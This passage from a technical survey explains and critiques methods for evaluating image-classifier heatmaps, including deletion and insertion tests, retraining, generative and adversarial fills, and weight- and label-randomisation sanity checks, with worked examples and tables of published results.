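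With pictures, the shape of the removed area also matters. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, tested heatmaps for three convolutional networks on three image collections. When they set the removed pixels to zero, removing pixels in random order damaged accuracy about as much as following Grad-CAM's order (0.763 against 0.762 on a normalised scale where higher means more damage). When they filled the removed pixels based on neighbouring ones, the random order scored 0.535 and Grad-CAM's order scored 0.800. The results with zeroed pixels were probably so close because a random order scatters black dots over the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's order blacks out one solid area.

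### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The user computes a heatmap for every training and test picture, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels carried important information. The new network was trained on altered pictures, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains the drop in accuracy.

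The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put those four last. Removing features in ranked order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

On photographs, three common methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) did no better than a random order. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map.

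The experiment took an enormous amount of computation because it involved training five new networks on each of 540 altered datasets. The method also tests a different network from the one that the heatmaps explain. Hooker and colleagues answer that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the conclusion is less clear, because two parts of a picture may carry the same information, and a new network can use the second part even if the original relied entirely on the first.

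Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe another problem, which they call the sign issue. ROAR first removes the parts of the picture with the highest attributions, so the parts with strongly negative attributions stay longest. For the three-region classifier's margin map, the pointed ears, C, would be the last region left. A new network could still separate cats from dogs by their ears, and its high accuracy would count against a correct map.

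In experiments with Integrated Gradients, 90% of the features were removed. A network retrained on the top-ranked 10% was over 20% more accurate than one retrained on the bottom 10%, so the map had identified useful evidence. When features were ranked by the absolute size of their attributions, removing the largest left accuracy 6% lower than random removal did. ROAR's finding that such maps are no better than chance therefore depends partly on how negative attributions are treated.

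They recommend keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and adjusting the existing network instead of training a new one. The version that needs the least computation adjusts only the last layer, which leaves most of the explained network unchanged. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The user still has to compute heatmaps for thousands of training pictures.

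### Less conspicuous fills

It takes less computation to keep the network unchanged and make the altered pictures look more normal. ROAD, which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. In the variant Hsieh and colleagues describe, each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. If a neighbour was also removed, the program solves for all the missing values together.

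The noise makes the outline of the filled area harder to detect. Without it, the network would still be able to recognize that a dog had been there from a smooth patch in the dog's shape. But the fill comes from the surrounding pixels, so it can preserve some of the evidence that the test is supposed to remove.

FUD, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. FUD keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with noise. After each step, it restores the kept pixels to their original values so that the new surroundings fit them. During the last 5% of the steps, it also uses the classifier's gradient to push the picture away from the class being tested, so that the generator doesn't add a new object of that class. The test measures how much of the class's probability remains as more low-ranked pixels are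 replaced, and a higher result indicates a better heatmap.

Zhu and colleagues measured how unusual the altered pictures were by testing how well an automatic detector could separate them from ordinary photographs. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

| Fill | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion and insertion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
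| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

For the convolutional network, ROAD achieves most of the improvement without an image generator. FUD's advantage is larger for the transformer.

Two other results offered in support of FUD are weaker evidence. The first is that FUD's pictures resemble the originals more closely than those of other tests, but a fill that restored the missing part perfectly would resemble the original most and remove nothing. The second is that the probability declines more steadily under FUD. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, a measure of steadiness that reaches 1 for an unbroken decline rose from 0.22 to 0.69. But a correct map need not give an unbroken decline. Removing the three-region classifier's regions from the lowest margin attribution to the highest gives dog probabilities of 0.690, 0.786, 0.786 and 0.574. The probability rises at first because the ears are removed first.

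The ranking of the 11 methods changed considerably with the test. Iterative Search Attribution came first on insertion but tenth on both deletion and FUD. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients came fifth on insertion and ninth on deletion but first on FUD. These rankings can't show which test is right, because nobody knew which evidence the networks had used.

FUD takes about 4 seconds per picture with the 100 generator steps the paper uses, or 0.4 seconds with ten. It also needs a generator trained on similar pictures, which may not exist for a rare type of medical scan. The fill isn't neutral, because the final steps use the classifier under test to lower the score.

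Cai and colleagues raise the more general concern that many attributions are relative to a baseline, so a test with a different fill may evaluate them on a comparison they weren't computed for. An Integrated Gradients map with a black baseline may accurately show the effect of replacing pixels with black, even if it does badly when a generator paints plausible grass over the dog.

### Adversarial replacement

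AIM (adversarial information masking) removes a region of a picture by replacing it with the same region from an adversarial copy, in which small changes to the pixels make the classifier fail. The program builds the copy in ten steps, each following the gradient in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Hsieh and colleagues set the size of the changes so that the full copy reduces accuracy to about chance. They then compare the loss of accuracy when the most relevant regions are replaced first with the loss when the least relevant are replaced first.

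This avoids large blacked-out areas and needs no image generator, but it requires access to the classifier's gradients and an adversarial copy of every picture. It also measures something slightly different from deletion, because the pasted pixels push the classifier away from the correct class. A region can be easy to attack without having contributed much to the original score, so the test might give higher scores to maps of sensitivity. Maps of the gradient's absolute size did rank first under AIM in the experiments on sound, but a relative of Grad-CAM ranked first for images.

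For each fill, Hsieh and colleagues checked whether the explanation methods rank the same under both orders of removal. The table gives the rank correlations for ImageNet, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones.

| Fill | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | RepVGG-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −0.620 | −0.549 | −0.313 |
| ROAD variant | 0.760 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| AIM | 0.486 | 0.554 | 0.605 |

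When removed inputs were filled with zeros, the methods that did well in one removal order tended to do badly in the other, much as *EvalAttAI* found for deletion and insertion. AIM was the most consistent fill in 30 of 48 combinations of data and network, many of them involving brain signals or sound. For the ImageNet photographs, the ROAD variant was more consistent than AIM on all three networks. The researchers acknowledge that consistency does not prove accuracy, because a fill that leaves evidence behind can also produce stable rankings.

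Their second check used random heatmaps. They argue that removing the "most relevant" and the "least relevant" regions of a random map should do equal damage, and that any difference reveals a bias in the fill. But in a random order, the first k regions and the last k are both random sets of the same size, so removing either does equal damage on average under any fill, however bad. A difference can come from too few random orders or an asymmetry in the program, but it can't measure how strange the altered pictures are. For images, zeros passed this check as well as AIM did (−0.001 and 0.000), despite their poor consistency.

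### Attention masking and the breast MRI study

Transformers make it possible to remove part of a picture without painting over it. Attention masking blocks a patch in the attention computation, so no other patch receives information from it. *READ* takes a similar approach for video networks that process patches in sequence, and includes only the kept patches. These techniques work only for suitable architectures and can remove only whole patches. A network trained on complete pictures may also respond oddly to missing patches, even though no false content replaces them.

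In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with three fixed fills on breast MRI scans. They used 1,022 single-breast scans, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, and kept 116 for testing. Their transformer analysed each scan slice by slice and then combined the slices.

They tested seven explanation methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only attention weights, so they give the same map for every class. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine attention with the gradient for one class. Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM combine that gradient with the network's activations.

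The fills were black, white, the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking. The "black" and "white" values were far outside the brightness range of the test scans. The table shows the deletion areas for the five methods that explain a particular class, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
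| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | **0.346** | 0.342 | 0.327 | **0.336** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | **0.332** | **0.323** | **0.336** |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat the random order by only 0.009, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the lead was 0.176. All the areas for black patches are close to one third, the value a three-class network would get if its confidence immediately dropped to an even split. The black patches probably disrupted the network so early that the order of removal hardly mattered.

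Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two smallest areas with every fill, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the fill strongly affects the ranking of methods therefore goes further than their figures support. The fill did change how clearly the methods stood out from chance. Some fixed fills still worked well in this respect, since using the darkest value in the scan gave a lead of 0.153, nearly as large as the lead with attention masking.

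Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also led on insertion with attention masking, with areas of 0.637 and 0.621, compared with 0.505 for a random order. Over the first 30% of the deletion, where lower is better, Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead, at 0.110 compared with 0.117 for Grad-CAM.

Comparing these methods with pure attention maps raises a question of fairness. A deletion test tracks the confidence in one class, so a method that knows the class has an advantage over one that doesn't. The researchers therefore made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. The deletion areas with attention masking were:

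| Method | Map for one class | Class-agnostic map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer Attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention Rollout | – | 0.413 |

(The paper gives two different areas for GMAR's class-specific map under attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445, without explaining the difference.)

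Without class information, the gradient methods no longer outperformed attention maps, and Grad-CAM became the worst of the seven. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the original advantage came from the class information and not from a better way of explaining. But the averaging removed the direction of the gradients as well as the class information, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

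The network was only moderately good, with 57% accuracy on the test scans, and found 53% of the malignant cases. A weak classifier can still have a faithful heatmap, but the study covers one task and one network. The researchers say it is unclear whether the same methods would perform best on a stronger model.

### Maps optimised for the test

A deletion score can become the goal of a method instead of a check on it. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a network called AHA to produce heatmaps with small deletion areas and large insertion areas. Normally, a program can't train on these scores directly, because a small change in an attribution either leaves the order as it was or makes two units swap places abruptly. They replaced the strict order with a soft one, in which each region can belong partly to the top k. A small change in its attribution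 then makes a small change to the altered picture, and training can follow the gradient of

loss = deletion area − insertion area.

The first three columns of results below are for ViT-B/16's predicted class on ImageNet, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills. The TIS method removes groups of patches and measures the output. "Average drop" is the percentage by which the score falls when the user dims each pixel according to its attribution.

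| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three more training steps on the test picture | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 12.5 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 11.2 | 1.167 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1857 | 0.5544 | 22.9 | 0.251 |

AHA's low deletion areas show that the training worked, but they are not independent evidence of faithfulness. A map can achieve a small area by finding the evidence that the classifier uses, or by finding the order of removal that disrupts the classifier fastest. Suppose that blacking out the body, A, lowered the three-region classifier's dog logit by an extra 5 because the result looked so odd. The order with the smallest deletion area would then start with A, although the body plays no part in the choice between "dog"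 and "cat". Cai and colleagues likewise point out that an order optimised to change the prediction need not reflect how the model behaves.

Schinagl and colleagues were aware of this risk. They expected that training on single pixels would exploit weaknesses of the particular network, so they ranked larger regions and varied the size and position of the grid at random. They also call deletion and insertion "proxy measures of explanation quality" and report further tests, including ROAD and overlap with object outlines. One of the further tests is close to the training goal because it uses the same kind of removal and only tracks accuracy instead of probability, so success on it adds little evidence. On average drop, which uses the size of the attributions as well as their order, TIS stayed ahead even after AHA's extra training steps.

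The same caution applies to choosing the best of several maps by their deletion and insertion results, as one variant of SLOC does.

### What to report

Because so many choices affect the result, a deletion area on its own can't be interpreted or compared with another. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) gives a good example of a description another team could follow.

| Choice | What the paper states | Why it matters |
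|---|---|---|
| Unit | Single pixels | Scattered pixels and solid patches disturb a network differently |
| Order | Least relevant first | Determines whether a large or a small area is good |
| Fill | The average of each colour channel | Can add evidence or make the picture strange |
| Steps | 128 levels, up to 90% removed | Stopping early tests only part of the ranking |
| Score | Softmax probability of the target class | A map of a different score may lose unfairly |
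| Pictures | Only correctly classified ones | The result doesn't cover maps of wrong answers |
| Area | Trapezoidal rule over the percentage removed | Sets the scale |

The largest possible area depends on the scale. If the probability stayed at 1, the area would be 90 in this paper, where the percentage runs from 0 to 90, and 1 in the formula at the start of this section. An area that Poolpol and colleagues report for the first 30% of the removal can't exceed 0.3.

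The report also has to give the area for random orders under the same fill, the number of those orders, and confidence intervals. It should say whether the method used the test, or pictures altered in the same way, to produce the map. If the aim is to choose a method for future pictures, the average area isn't enough, because the method with the best average can still do worse than others on many pictures. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, suggest ranking the methods on each picture and measuring how well the rankings agree with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha. A value of 1 means every picture gives the same ranking, and a value near 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance.

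## Testing whether the heatmap depends on the model and the class

Deletion and insertion tests change the picture, whereas two other tests keep it fixed and change either the classifier's weights or the class that the heatmap explains. If the change alters what the score depends on but the heatmap stays the same, the heatmap can't be explaining that score.

An edge detector's output should fail a test of whether a heatmap depends on the model and the class, because the detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Yet its outline of a dog looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "dog". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared edge maps with the heatmaps of common methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and some of the pairs looked strikingly alike.

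### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test with five steps.

1. Compute the heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map for the same picture again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.
5. Repeat the test with one random layer at a time, to find out which layers the map depends on.

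The comparison used four measures: the rank correlation of the attributions with signs, the same correlation with absolute values, and two measures from image processing, structural similarity (SSIM) and the correlation of edge directions. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches and equals 1 for identical maps. Comparing gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise gave scores within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

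The main experiment randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network for ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. On a skeletal X-ray, Guided Backpropagation also gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate the patient's age and one with random weights.

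Part of this result came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug that kept the two guided methods' maps identical when the early layers changed. With the bug fixed, randomizing the last layer still left the Guided Backpropagation map unchanged. The last layer computes the class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't explain them.

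Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. A row of four pixels, two black (0) and two white (1), shows why. The trained weights are 2, −1, 3 and 1, and the random ones are −1, 2, −2 and 2.

| Gradient × Input | Black | Black | White | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Random weights | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is −0.33 with signs and 0.94 with absolute values. A black pixel gets 0 whatever its weight, so the shape of the white part remains in the map. Similarly, the bird in one ImageNet photograph remained visible after several stages of randomisation, although the signed correlation dropped to zero almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor guide. Sundararajan and Taly replied that Integrated Gradients passes the test if one keeps the signs. They have a good case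 because the sign is part of the attribution.

### Randomising the labels

The second test of Adebayo and colleagues shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network on them. The network can reach over 95% accuracy on these pictures only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The user then compares its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. For example, if a network were trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and the heatmaps stayed the same, they would explain nothing about the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

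On handwritten digits, the maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit. The maps from Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input changed sign in many places but kept the digit's shape, which could mislead someone who looks only at the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate and name objects.

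### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the picture

Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed that, for a small convolutional network with random weights, this makes the map approach the input image as the number of filters grows, whichever class the map is meant to explain.

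Suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 1), and there are 100 copies each of the filters (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Only the first two kinds respond, because their products with the patch are positive. Every filter has a random weight of +1 or −1 for each class. In the plain gradient, each pixel receives the sum of 100 random signs, which is typically around 10 or −10 and differs between classes. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative weights, which leaves about 50 filters of each responding kind for any class. The map is therefore close to (50, 50), or 50 times the patch. Filters pointing in all directions would reproduce the pattern of any patch in this way.

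The averaging works because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that a close match needs at most about a thousand filters when each covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. A fully connected network, where every neuron takes input from the whole picture, gave a worse likeness with 70,000 neurons than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. The convolutional layers filter out patches without edges or other learned patterns, and the later layers pass on nearly the same remainder for every class. When Nie and colleagues randomised only the later, fully connected layers of VGG-16, the map hardly changed, but randomising the first convolutional layer blurred it. Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on the model, but mostly on the layers that detect patterns and hardly at all on those that turn the patterns into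 a decision.

### Why positive shares converge

Some versions of LRP fail for a different reason. They pass relevance back only along positive contributions, which makes the maps less noisy. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and uses the matrix

Z = [0.6 0.3; 0.4 0.7],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The first column means that the first neuron of the upper layer sends 60% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40% to the second. An explanation of "dog" starts with all the relevance on the first output and an explanation of "cat" with all of it on the second.

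| Layers passed | Relevance for "dog" | Relevance for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.428, 0.572) |

The difference between the two explanations shrinks to 30% of its size at each layer, and after five layers they are almost the same. Every pair in the table still adds up to 1, so checking the total doesn't reveal the problem.

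Sixt and colleagues prove that this also happens for a sequence of different non-negative matrices, if the sequence approaches a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Multiplying by such a matrix mixes its columns in non-negative amounts, so the result lies in the cone between them, and the cone narrows with every layer. In the end, the output layer can change only the length or sign of the result, and rescaling the heatmap's colours removes the difference in length.

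Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix [1 −1; 1 1] turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 1). The two vectors stay at right angles after any number of these layers. LRP's basic rule keeps negative shares and doesn't converge.

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by passing two random relevance vectors down from the same layer and computing the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 for identical directions. The cosine reached at least 0.99 for every method with modified backward rules except LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and when the researchers removed this mixing, it converged too.

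A common compromise uses LRP's basic rule for the last layers and a rule that mostly uses positive contributions for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, changing the weights changed only the brightness of each area in these heatmaps, not the details within it.

### Asking about another class

In the class-switch check, the user computes a second heatmap of the same picture for another class, with no need for random weights. Cynthia Rudin gave a well-known example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). One heatmap shows the evidence for classifying a photograph of a dog as a Siberian husky, and another shows the evidence for classifying it as a transverse flute. Both highlight the dog's face and look essentially the same. A viewer who saw only the first might take it as a good reason for the label "husky".

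Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Nie and colleagues likewise found, on 10,000 photographs, that switching the class changed gradient maps far more than Guided Backpropagation maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same.

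Pure attention maps fail the class test because their calculation never uses the class. A transformer computes its attention weights from the picture before the final layer, and only that layer separates the classes. Displaying the weights, or multiplying them together across layers, therefore gives the same map for every class. This is why two of the methods in the breast MRI study gave one map for all three diagnoses. Such a map may show how information moved through the network, but not why one class scored highest.

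However, similar maps for different classes can both be correct. In the three-region classifier, the correct maps for the two logits overlap heavily because the furry body, A, supports both animals.

| Score explained | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat logit | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dog minus cat | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat minus dog | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

The cosine between the two logit maps is 0.94, although both maps are exactly right. The two margin maps are opposites, with a cosine of −1, but taking absolute values makes them identical. The check is therefore most informative with signed maps of the margin. Similarly, the dog's face could affect both the husky and flute logits, perhaps in opposite directions, and two unsigned maps wouldn't show the difference.

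### Objections to the randomisation test

A sound method can fail this test because of the choice of task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random one may respond to it too, so correct heatmaps for the two networks can look alike.

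Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct heatmap for a trained network had to differ from the one for a random network. In one task, each picture paired an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy. In the example maps, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method and may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

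Their result shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, but not that it responds to the class. The baboon was irrelevant to every label, so the network could learn to filter it out in the layers before the final ones, and Guided Backpropagation reflects those earlier layers.

Another objection concerns the similarity score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that it rewards noise. One factor in the SSIM of two maps is

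(2σ(AB) + c) / (σ²(A) + σ²(B) + c),

where σ(AB) is the covariance of the maps in a patch, σ²(A) and σ²(B) are their variances, and c is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is 0 and the score is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, so part of their success may come from the noise.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful map should keep some of its pattern:

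- If the untouched lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the score depend on it.
- A skip connection carries its signal around a random layer. When they randomised one layer near the end of ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated with the old ones, and the LRP map barely changed.
- Strong activations tend to dominate under random weights as well. Suppose that a neuron receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, the strong ones are at least ten times larger, and together they raise the output. By the paper's formula, the weak inputs contribute more than the strong ones at most about 3% of the time.

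The skip-connection argument is strongest when only one layer is random. It is a weaker defence of a map that persists when every later layer is random, and it doesn't explain why a map stays the same when only the class changes.

Binder and colleagues, several of whom had developed LRP, started from a conflict between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods in the randomisation test, but clearly better when the researchers replaced the top-ranked patches with blurred ones. Both results can be true because most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, and blurring it lowers the correct class's score even if the map would have highlighted the same object for any class. The researchers accept that a map should respond to the model's weights, but they recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether it responds at all, not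 to rank the methods that pass.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a single explanation for Guided Backpropagation and the positive versions of LRP. These methods all discard terms that point away from the input, so the maps align with the input image as long as the weights point evenly in all directions, as random weights usually do. When they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. They also traced maps back from only the strongest or only the weakest tenth of the active neurons. From the higher layers, both gave the same map, which is evidence against strong activations being the main cause.

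Zheng and colleagues infer that these methods are not inherently insensitive to the upper layers, and that their maps show which information the network uses rather than how much each pixel matters. The first claim is correct, but responding to deleted weights is a weak requirement. A map that looks the same after random numbers replace the learned weights can't show what the network has learned, which is what a user wants to know.

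### How closely maps follow predictions

Comparing one trained network with one random network is a crude test. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) used 30,000 small trained networks for each of four image collections. The networks shared an architecture with three convolutional layers but differed in training settings, such as the optimiser, the learning rate and the starting weights. For each picture, they measured how much changing a setting altered the prediction and the heatmap, then correlated the two effects. An explanation that simply repeated the prediction would have a correlation of 1.

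Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM reached at most about 0.5. To separate the influence of the prediction from that of the settings, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions among the networks, recomputed the maps and measured how far the correlation dropped. By this measure, the methods fell further short of the ideal in more accurate networks. Grad-CAM did worse than expected from its success in the randomisation test.

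The networks were much less accurate than current ones on CIFAR-10. Even the best 1% classified only 50% to 57% of its pictures correctly, though the best reached 97% to 98% on handwritten digits. The researchers also set negative attributions to 0, which removes evidence against a class.

A more basic problem with the ideal is that two networks can give the same prediction for different reasons, as when one recognises a horse and the other a source tag in the corner. Faithful maps of the two should differ, so a correlation below 1 doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. The study can't show how much of the shortfall reflects real differences in what the networks used.

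### What a pass is worth

A faithful heatmap must change when the weights or class change, if that change alters what the score depends on. A user can check whether it does by measuring how much covering the highlighted region affects the score, before and after changing the weights or class. If the region matters equally in both cases, an unchanged map is correct.

A heatmap method can pass these tests without explaining the network's decision. For example, a program that generated random colours from the network's weights would produce a completely new map whenever the weights changed. Grad-CAM passes, yet it can highlight parts of a picture that cannot affect the network's output.

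Recent papers sometimes claim more than this test can show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of a vision transformer designed to be interpretable and finds little similarity between the old and new maps. It concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) examines whether a network that recognises 38 hand signs relies on the hand or on the background. Ahmed and Syfullah computed Grad-CAM maps, ran deletion and insertion tests, and randomised the network's weights from the top down. The randomisation can show that the maps don't merely trace edges, but the evidence that the network uses the hand has to come from the deletion and insertion tests.

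## Testing heatmaps where the model's evidence is known

Grad-CAM passes the weight-randomisation test, but this shows only that its maps depend on the network's weights. To test whether a heatmap highlights the right place, researchers need a network whose evidence they already know, so that they can attribute an unexpected heatmap to the heatmap method rather than the network. They can block part of the picture so that it can't affect the score, plant a signal in the training pictures and confirm that the network relies on it, or set all the weights by hand.

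### A network that cannot see part of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a version of VGG16 whose output does not depend on the bottom of the picture. The convolutional layers turn a 224 × 224 pixel picture into a 14 × 14 grid of activations, and the next layer takes weighted sums over the whole grid. The researchers permanently set the weights for the bottom nine rows of the grid to 0. Each position in the remaining five rows responds to a large patch of the picture, so these rows still carry information from well below the middle. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, cannot affect the output.

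After training on ImageNet, the network still placed the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of the validation pictures, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block. The drop is small because objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre.

Each test picture contained two animals of the same class, one of them in the unseen strip. The researchers made 100 pictures by joining the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another, and 100 more with an image generator that they asked for one animal stacked on top of another. A correct heatmap leaves the lower animal blank. To measure how far a map departs from this, they calculated

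μ = 100 · ‖bottom 54 rows of the map‖ / ‖whole map‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A map that stays out of the strip scores 0, and one that lies entirely inside it scores 100. A map coloured evenly over the picture would score 49.1, because the square root of 0.241 is 0.491.

All the methods in the table combine the activation maps of a convolutional layer and differ in how they weight them.

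| Method | Source of the weights | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | The score when the activation map masks the picture | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | The fall in the score without the activation map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | The average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | The gradient, averaged in proportion to the activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
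| Grad-CAM++ | The gradient and higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | A search for weights that keep the masked picture's score high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | The main pattern in the activations | 51.7 | 55.8 |

EigenCAM scored slightly worse than an evenly coloured map because it uses only the activations, and the convolutional layers respond to the lower animal even though later layers don't use the result. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 means that only about 5% of the map's summed squares are in the strip, since μ is a ratio of square roots. The correct amount is still 0, and a viewer who saw colour on the lower animal would wrongly conclude that it had helped the classifier.

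Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for a small network with random weights whose final layer does not use the lower half of the picture. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's average value is positive wherever the picture isn't black, including in the lower half. The average is positive only because the display step sets negative values to 0. Before that step, the value at any position is as likely to be negative as positive. The trained network is therefore stronger evidence than this result.

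### How averaging moves the evidence

Let A(f, p) be the activation of map f at position p, and let G(f, p) be the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation. With N positions, Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over each activation map,

α(f) = (1/N) Σ G(f, p), summed over all positions p,

and then uses this one weight everywhere in the map:

Grad-CAM(p) = Σ α(f) · A(f, p), summed over all maps f.

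Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, left out the averaging:

HiResCAM(p) = Σ G(f, p) · A(f, p), summed over all maps f.

Both methods usually set negative values to 0 afterwards and enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

A simple example network has one activation map with two positions. The activations are (1, 1), and the final layer's weights are (2, 0), so the logit is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2. The gradients equal the weights. Grad-CAM averages them to 1 and returns (1, 1), while HiResCAM returns (2, 0). Both maps add up to 2, but the second position can't affect the logit, so only HiResCAM's map is right. The table shows what happens when the activations change and the weights stay the same.

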